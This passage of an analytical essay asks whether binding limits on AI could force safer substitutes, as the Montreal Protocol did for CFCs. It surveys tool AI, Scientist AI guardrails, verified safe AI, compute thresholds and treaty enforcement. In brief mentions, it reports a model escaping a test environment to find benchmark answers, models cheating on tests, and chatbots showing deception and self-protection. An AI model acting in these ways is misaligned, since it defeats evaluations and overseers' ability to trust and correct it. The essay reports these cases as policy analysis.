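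Filtering does nothing about misalignment. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, and InternetUA lists Moonshot's models among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's tests. Filtering has worked for biology in the laboratory. It is already used for hacking in a product that anyone can download, and has reduced the hazard slightly there.

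### Tools in place of agents

Some researchers would rather change the kind of AI that people build. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a document, another might design a circuit, and a third might test the design. Other services would develop new ones. Together they could do anything a general agent can do, without any single system having long-term aims of its own.

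Aguirre's essay offers a way to decide which AI systems to avoid. It treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties and argues that most of the danger comes from systems with a high degree of all three. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is extremely capable at one task but does not act on its own. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. Aguirre wants companies to build such "Tool AI" and not systems that combine a high degree of all three properties.

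Like pump sprays and no-clean soldering in the ozone case, narrow AI tools work better for some uses than others. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than a general agent would without it, and general agents now call such programs when they need a structure. But no existing set of narrow tools would do a software engineer's work for a day.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued against relying on tool AIs in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the argument is that a tool has to wait for a person, who soon slows the work down. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each taking an AI system one minute, and a person needs ten minutes to check and approve each step. An agent finishes in 100 minutes and the supervised tool in 1,100. A company that requires a person's approval at each step will lose work to one that does not.

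Gwern expected agents to become more intelligent than tools as well as faster, because a system that can choose its own actions can also choose which calculation to try next, which example to learn from or which experiment to run.

Mathematics has since provided a rough test, in which general systems overtook narrow ones on a task that looked well suited to specialists. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, one of them for geometry. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some of the solutions took days. A year later a version of the company's general-purpose model, Gemini, reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the time human contestants get, and OpenAI's general-purpose model reached the same standard.

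Drexler's proposal holds up against this better than it might seem, because a bounded service can contain a general model. The service is bounded because it gets one task, a budget and no reason to act after the task ends. Many companies already restrict their agents this way. But the restriction is in the software around the model, and anyone can remove it by putting the model in a loop that feeds its answers back as new instructions. Aguirre accepts that tools will not win by themselves and wants legal limits on the alternative, which leaves open whether such limits would produce better tools. Narrow systems are sold at scale for particular tasks, but they are a replacement for general agents only in principle.

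### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. Bengio's group thinks that much of the deception and self-protection in today's chatbots comes from training them to imitate and please people.

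The system would answer a question about harm by weighing all the theories that fit the evidence:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose the data leave two theories of how a drug works. One has a 95 per cent probability and predicts harm in 0.1 per cent of cases. The other has a 5 per cent probability and predicts harm in 40 per cent. The average is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.021

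or about 2 per cent. An average can hide an unlikely theory that would be disastrous if true. In the 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and a partly overlapping group therefore studied a more cautious rule, which looks for the most alarming theory that is still plausible. Here that gives 40 per cent. A safety limit of 5 per cent would let the drug through on the average and stop it under the cautious rule. The group proved bounds on the risk under certain assumptions and left open how to compute them for a large system.

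Critics can object that a machine that answers every question well is easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again, and a simple program can ask the questions in the user's place. Bengio's group accepts that people could misuse the system in this way and would restrict access to it. Critics can also object that science requires action, because someone has to choose and run the experiments. Gwern's argument applies to laboratories as well as offices.

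The reply is to use Scientist AI alongside agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. Gas detectors played a similar role in spray-can factories, where they made flammable propellants tolerable without replacing them. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, so a developer would have to keep both at the frontier and pay for both.

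In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system, with about $30 million from donors. DuPont alone spent more than that on CFC substitutes in 1989, before adjusting for inflation. The strongest AI models of 2026 all come from companies that train agents. The full Scientist AI is known in principle, and the theory for the guardrail is somewhat further along than the full system.

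### Systems with a safety guarantee

Engineers who design a bridge calculate that it will hold, and some researchers want the same kind of assurance for AI. David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set out a framework in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world;
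- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model, and which others can check.

A guarantee may be a probability. Suppose the verifier proves that, in the world model, the chance of breaking the specification is at most ε. The real world differs from the model, and this may raise the chance by up to δ. There may also be harm that the specification fails to forbid, with probability at most γ. Then

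P(harm) ≤ ε + δ + γ

Better proofs reduce only ε.

Writing the proofs used to take the most work. In 2009 an Australian team finished verifying seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including the tools. In 2026 AI greatly reduced the labor such work required. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a paper from Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

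These results remove a serious objection to Dalrymple's proposal, that nobody could write proofs long enough for a large system. They also make it possible to rely on work from an untrusted AI system, because a small program can check the proof regardless of who wrote it. Verified software could reduce some kinds of misuse directly, since an attacker cannot exploit a flaw that a proof has ruled out.

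Mathematicians had a large advantage, however, because they agreed on what they were trying to prove. Bernhard Riemann stated the conjecture in 1859, and experts can read its formal version and agree that it matches what Riemann meant. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe. A rule against causing any deaths would forbid driving an ambulance. A rule against making toxic substances would need a definition of toxic, and chemists could not tell from the formula of HCFC-133a that it would cause tumours. The requirements for CFC substitutes covered a much simpler hazard and still left out the climate.

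The world model is as hard to get right. Andrew Dickson argued in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof about physical events needs accurate data on starting conditions, and that nobody can measure a human body or a city in enough detail. Even the seL4 proof, which concerns only a computer program, assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe. In 2018 researchers showed that many processors leaked secrets through the timing of their operations, which the original proof did not cover.

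Supporters of the approach answer that a partial guarantee is still worth having. Dalrymple designed a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, around AI systems for bounded tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. Engineers can state what a safe grid is because they already keep its frequency and the load on each line within known limits. Verified programs such as seL4 already run in real equipment. A full guarantee for a general agent that writes code, sends email and talks to people exists only in principle, because nobody has yet written the specification the agent would have to meet.

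## Could binding limits on AI bring a safer substitute into being?

None of the candidates for a safer kind of AI has reached every stage of readiness. Most CFC substitutes had not reached every stage either when delegates met in Montreal, and companies finished them because they expected rules. Some writers conclude that governments need not wait for a safe AI system before limiting unsafe ones. This approach, called technology forcing, sets a legal limit that existing technology cannot yet meet at acceptable cost, so that firms must develop what is missing.

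Technology forcing has worked outside the ozone case. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90 per cent, and the industry's leaders told Congress that they could not do it. *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, retells a story from a book by the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon. In the story, a General Motors engineer followed a committee staff member to the men's room during a meeting and admitted that the company could build a clean car if Congress ordered one. Carmakers met the limits some years late, mainly with catalytic converters.

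California was less successful with batteries. In 1990 it required 2 per cent of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 to produce no exhaust. It dropped that deadline in 1996 because electric cars still cost too much and had too little range.

### Who draws the comparison, and what they infer

The podcast's guest was Solomon, who went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find the cause of the ozone hole. The hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns about the harms of social media and AI. They take the Montreal Protocol as proof that people can stop a race that looks unstoppable. In *From Ozone to AI*, a newsletter published with the episode, the group calls inevitability a spell that people can break.

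Solomon was more guarded. She thinks governments acted on ozone because the danger was personal (skin cancer) and perceptible (a hole on a satellite map), and because practical solutions existed. She called it an "urban myth" that companies had the substitutes ready, and the historical record supports her. But CFCs were not a major source of income for their producers. She expected AI companies to think about the enormous sums they could make, and to change course only under public pressure.

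The episode and its notes give the impression that the treaty began with more countries and a weaker limit than it did. The notes, Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), say that representatives of all 198 UN members met in Montreal in 1987. The UN has only 193 members even now, and only 55 states took part; 198 is the number of parties to the treaty today. A correction on the same page repeats the mistake by changing Harris's figure of 190 signatories to 198. Solomon's figure of about 25 countries at the start is about right, but she described the original treaty as only a freeze, when it already scheduled a cut of half.

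In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) cite the Protocol in support of a treaty that would give a single international facility the sole right to train AI systems above a set size. The facility would look for safer designs. Their precedent is the move from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology". HFCs replaced CFCs in only a small share of their uses, so the ozone case gives little support for a planned move to one better technology. Their other example, leaded petrol, fits better, because unleaded petrol could not compete at first and improved after governments restricted the leaded kind.

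Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability, uses the comparison more modestly. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), he cites Montreal and several arms-control treaties to show that governments have done similar things before, but adds that these precedents do not make the task easy. In a forum post, Baxter proposes a treaty modelled on the Protocol that would cap the size of training runs. Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, would copy the Protocol's measurable indicators and its penalties for staying out. She suggests legally binding tests of what an AI system can do, and a loss of market access for countries that leave.

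Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list three conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success: scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternatives, and financial arrangements that poorer countries could accept. They think AI is a harder case because it moves faster, involves more kinds of actor and brings more immediate competitive stakes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares the harm CFCs did to people who never used them with the emissions from data centres, but this comparison has no bearing on substitutes.

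### The argument in full

The claim that limits on AI would call forth a safer substitute, as limits on CFCs did, needs six premises:

1. Researchers know roughly where to look for the substitute.
2. Governments can write the limit in measurable terms.
3. The leading firms expect to gain from the switch.
4. The switch adds little to what the final user pays.
5. Countries inside the agreement can penalise those outside it.
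6. There is time to tighten the limit in steps before serious harm.

All six held for CFCs in 1987, at least roughly.

### Do researchers know where to look?

AI researchers have several directions to explore, but they have no list of candidates like the chemists' list of compounds, and no property that would identify a safer design as the absence of chlorine did for CFC substitutes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs, and that the designs they mention could not compete with ordinary models that were given more computing power.

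A supporter of limits can answer that chemists in 1974 did not foresee much of what replaced CFCs either, such as a solder flux made from Brazilian plants. Harris similarly argued on the podcast that people must commit to another path before they know what it is.

It is harder to confirm that an AI system is safe than that a CFC substitute works, so the comparison fails on this point. Electronics engineers could soon see whether a new flux worked, because a badly cleaned circuit board corrodes. An AI system that behaves well in every test may still behave differently in use. A limit could therefore prompt a wide search for a safer substitute whose result nobody can confirm, and it would give companies a reason to announce success early. The comparison is strongest for dangerous knowledge, since researchers can measure how much a model knows about biological weapons before and after they filter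 its training data.

### Can governments measure what they limit?

The Protocol counts tonnes, weighted by ozone depletion potential. Most proposals for AI count compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

compute = number of chips × operations per second × seconds

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews thresholds for training compute that run from 10²¹ operations, in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁶, in a reporting rule that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump cancelled. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip when these proposals appeared, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision training needs. If training achieves 40 per cent of that, 10,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

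| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Time for 10,000 H100 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | The MAGIC proposal | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act | 1 month |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's cancelled rule | 9½ months |

Officials can check compute because chips are physical objects and cloud companies already track large jobs. But ozone depletion potential measures the damage a chemical does, whereas compute only tends to rise with a model's ability, and better methods keep weakening that link. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, a model that needs 8 × 10²⁵ operations today would need about 9 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below the European threshold. Miotti and Wasil would therefore review their threshold every year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute rules, suggest reviews as often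 as every couple of months.

A cap on compute has a deeper flaw as a way to bring about a safer substitute. The limit on CFCs did not cover HFC-134a, because its ozone depletion potential is zero, so a company that developed it could sell as much as it liked. But a cap on compute treats safe and unsafe systems of the same size alike. It rewards research into getting more ability from fewer operations, which could make the hazard worse. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves warn that techniques for matching a large model's abilities with a smaller one, if they got out, could make the largest models much more capable.

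A treaty can avoid this by using compute only to decide which systems need inspection. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional treaty", under which a network of government AI safety institutes would audit any model above a compute threshold, along with the company's security and management, and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a related proposal, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate at each one before going further.

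| Proposal | Rule above the threshold | What a safer design earns its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | No training | Nothing while the ban lasts |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Only the shared facility may train | Nothing for a private firm |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits, with power to pause | Permission to continue |
| Altman and Brockman | Proof of adequate safeguards | Permission to continue |

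Only the last two would work as the Protocol did, and both depend on tests that are not yet reliable. Scholefield and colleagues call AI model testing an immature science and quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which says its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti says that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably harmless in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests starting from evidence that would convince any policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether novices with AI help get further than those without, and designing cheaper tests to match it.

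OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one common yardstick. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers can calculate it with little computation and compare results if they use the same text. But later training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a regulator would still need to test models' behaviour.

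### Would the leading firms gain?

CFCs were a minor product for DuPont, which expected to earn more from the substitutes, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. Scher contrasts the CFC market of the time, worth about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion, but a share price reflects many years of expected profit, so sales are a fairer comparison. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had taken $115.8 billion in one quarter. At that rate, its annual sales would be about 46 times Scher's figure for CFCs. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, points out that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and that AI's large benefits make restraint much harder to argue for.

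A firm can also gain from a rule because the rule binds its rivals, which is partly why DuPont backed the Protocol. In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with other developers, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI later promised, in a statement of its policy aims, to argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop. The company reasons that a developer who holds back alone loses ground to the others.

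Sceptics have reason to discount these offers. Altman and Brockman's proposal does not specify where the threshold would lie or what would count as passing. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so a pause would have disrupted its business less than usual. And an established company can benefit from safety rules that are too expensive for a newcomer. These doubts don't make the offers worthless, since DuPont's motives were mixed too. But in 1986 DuPont could tell governments that it would supply alternatives in about five years, whereas OpenAI's offers cover when to stop but not what it would sell in place of its current systems.

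### How much would users pay?

A new refrigerant added less than $20 to the price of a car. Safety measures for AI may be similarly cheap for each user. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If computing makes up half the price of a service, the monitoring would add 10 per cent to it. A customer who pays $5 for work that a person would charge $100 for would hardly object to paying $5.50.

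The larger drawback would be delay. A car with HFC-134a cooled its passengers about as well as one with CFC-12, so drivers gave up almost nothing. If a limit holds back a more capable AI system for a year, people lose whatever that system would have done in that year, including any medical research.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows what can happen when governments limit something that has no cheap substitute. It required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, but most of the world's energy came from fossil fuels, and nothing could replace them at a similar price. Sunstein's article comparing the Montreal and Kyoto protocols gives estimates for the United States. Kyoto would cost the country $325 billion and bring only $12 billion in benefits, partly because developing countries had no limits and their emissions would keep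 rising. The benefits were about a twenty-seventh of the costs, whereas for the 1987 cuts in CFCs they were about 170 times the costs.

In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that left developing countries without limits or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Canada joined and later withdrew without penalty because the treaty had no trade measures.

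Solar power became cheap after governments, chiefly those of Germany and China, subsidised panels until mass production brought the price down. Governments can therefore help create a substitute by funding it as well as by banning the product it would replace. They could try funding safer AI in the same way.

Whether limits on AI would resemble Montreal or Kyoto depends on how likely a government thinks disaster is. Suppose a country gains V if it builds a very powerful system and keeps control of it, and loses L if control fails, which has probability q. Building is worthwhile if

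(1 − q) × V > q × L, which means q < V / (V + L)

If the loss would be ten times the gain, the break-even risk is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 2 per cent would see a limit as being like the Kyoto Protocol, a large sacrifice for little return. One that puts it at 20 per cent would have reason to hold back even alone, as the United States did with CFCs.

Scher argues that superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, gives its owner no advantage, because a misaligned one would kill its owner too. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) treats the race as a permanent prisoner's dilemma, with an unequalled prize for whoever defects. The disagreement depends on q, which Scher assumes is high and the paper assumes is low. The US government could estimate skin cancers before it decided on CFCs, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate q. The calculation also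 leaves out rivals. A country that expects others to build the system anyway avoids little danger by abstaining.

### Could members penalise outsiders?

Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. The nearest equivalent for AI is restricting the supply of chips. Hausenloy and colleagues propose denying outsiders the chips, their designs and the machines that make them. Scher explains that this might work because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies key machines. By his estimate, which he calls speculative, about three factories produce all the main processors. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because a site with 50,000 H100 chips uses about as much electricity as 50,000 average homes.

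Scher's draft treaty would cover sites as small as a cluster equivalent to eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000, but he admits that inspectors might miss many of these. Inspectors would also have to find out how owners were using the declared chips. One idea is to slow the connections between groups of chips, since training needs a constant exchange of data while answering users' questions needs very little. Another is to rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. Both ideas are at an early stage. The draft would also ban research into better AI methods, and Scher lists the difficulty of checking compliance as one of the plan's weak points.

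The Montreal Protocol faced the same problem with circuit boards, which show no trace of the solvent used to clean them. Software written by a banned AI system would likewise show no trace of its origin. The system itself is a file that anyone who has it can send abroad.

A penalty only has to be larger than the gain from staying out of the treaty. Refusing to supply chips would be a heavy penalty as long as three factories dominate production, and a lighter one as more countries learn to make their own. But the gain from staying out could also be far larger than the profit from selling refrigerators. The treaty would need both the United States and China. Solomon recalls that their presidents worked together on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Raskin suggested that China might ban uncontrollable systems at home first if it became convinced of the danger, though he was not sure how believable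 that was.

### Is there time to tighten in steps?

Nine years passed between the first agreement on CFCs and the end of production in rich countries. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 and gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. In those five years, AI went from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures.

Solomon judges any new technology by how hard a mistake would be to undo. CFCs do badly on this test because CFC-12 lasts about a century in the atmosphere, but the damage built up slowly enough for governments to see it and respond. An AI developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Scher compares continued AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake before seeing the edge.

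*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against picturing danger as a cliff. Climate campaigners treated 1.5°C of warming that way, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, they had to explain that all was not lost. A treaty based on a single danger level for AI could lose its authority in the same way if developers passed that level and no disaster followed.

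Treaty drafters have tried to save time by agreeing on the steps in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from Scher's institute, describes a staged path from present arrangements to a full halt. Under the conditional treaty, governments would already have the power to pause if an audit went badly, so they would not need to negotiate during a crisis. That would shorten the later steps but not the first, which still needs signatures and ratifications. Of the six premises, this is the one AI is least likely to meet.

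### What have rules and company standards achieved so far?

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which paused some of its training in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its Preparedness Framework. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had moved resources to safety.

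These steps may have been a response to the limit, since safety research grew as a model approached the threshold, but the break-in happened at almost the same time and nobody can separate the two causes. The same is true of the treaty's effect on CFC research and that of the alarming ozone measurements of March 1988. Unlike DuPont, which could lobby over the Protocol's limits but not rewrite them, OpenAI wrote its own threshold and, as Constantin reported, began rewriting the framework after a model approached it.

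The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a standard stopping a product. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so political pressure may have played a part. The Trump administration had already intervened that June, when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

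The effect of binding law is harder to find. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The company said some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. On that account, the law mostly required what the company already did. The EU's enforcement powers may change this, because the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But those powers are four months old, and the rise in patents on CFC substitutes did not become statistically significant until 1989, two years after the treaty. A fair test would copy Dugoua's method and compare safety research with other AI research before and after the rules took effect.

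Some safety work manages the risks of existing AI without producing a safer substitute. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the isolation, alignment tests, monitoring and protections against misuse that the company applies between research and public release. These measures resemble the machines that garages used to recover and recycle CFC-12 while cars kept using the same gas. They could allow time to develop a safer design, as recycling did for the new refrigerants.

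### Could limits hold back safety research?

Some researchers fear that limits would slow the work on safer AI they are meant to encourage. A cap would prevent researchers from studying faults that appear only in more capable models. It would also deny them better research tools, since developers increasingly use their best models to do the research. When OpenAI paused its most capable models to work on safety, it stopped evaluating them as well as training them, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that bringing all advanced research into one facility could slow it, because a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so developers might advance several steps at once when it ended, with less chance to learn from each.

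Advocates of limits reply that existing models still offer plenty to study. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk in the company's existing models, and researchers can improve such methods without a larger model. Scher's draft would let people keep using current systems and running small experiments, as long as nobody had yet trained a dangerous system. OpenAI's pause also freed people and computers for safety work. Under a conditional treaty, developers could still train larger models under inspection.

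The objection is stronger against a total ban than against inspection, because some faults may not show in small models. A ban could exempt safety research, as the Protocol exempts laboratory uses, but the Protocol's record with exemptions is poor. The feedstock exemption now delays the ozone layer's recovery by years. For the pesticide methyl bromide, the parties allowed continued use wherever its loss would cause "significant market disruption", and American strawberry growers kept using it for about a decade after the 2005 deadline. An exemption for AI safety research would need its own ceiling on compute and an outside body to approve each project, since almost any developer could describe its next large training run as safety research.
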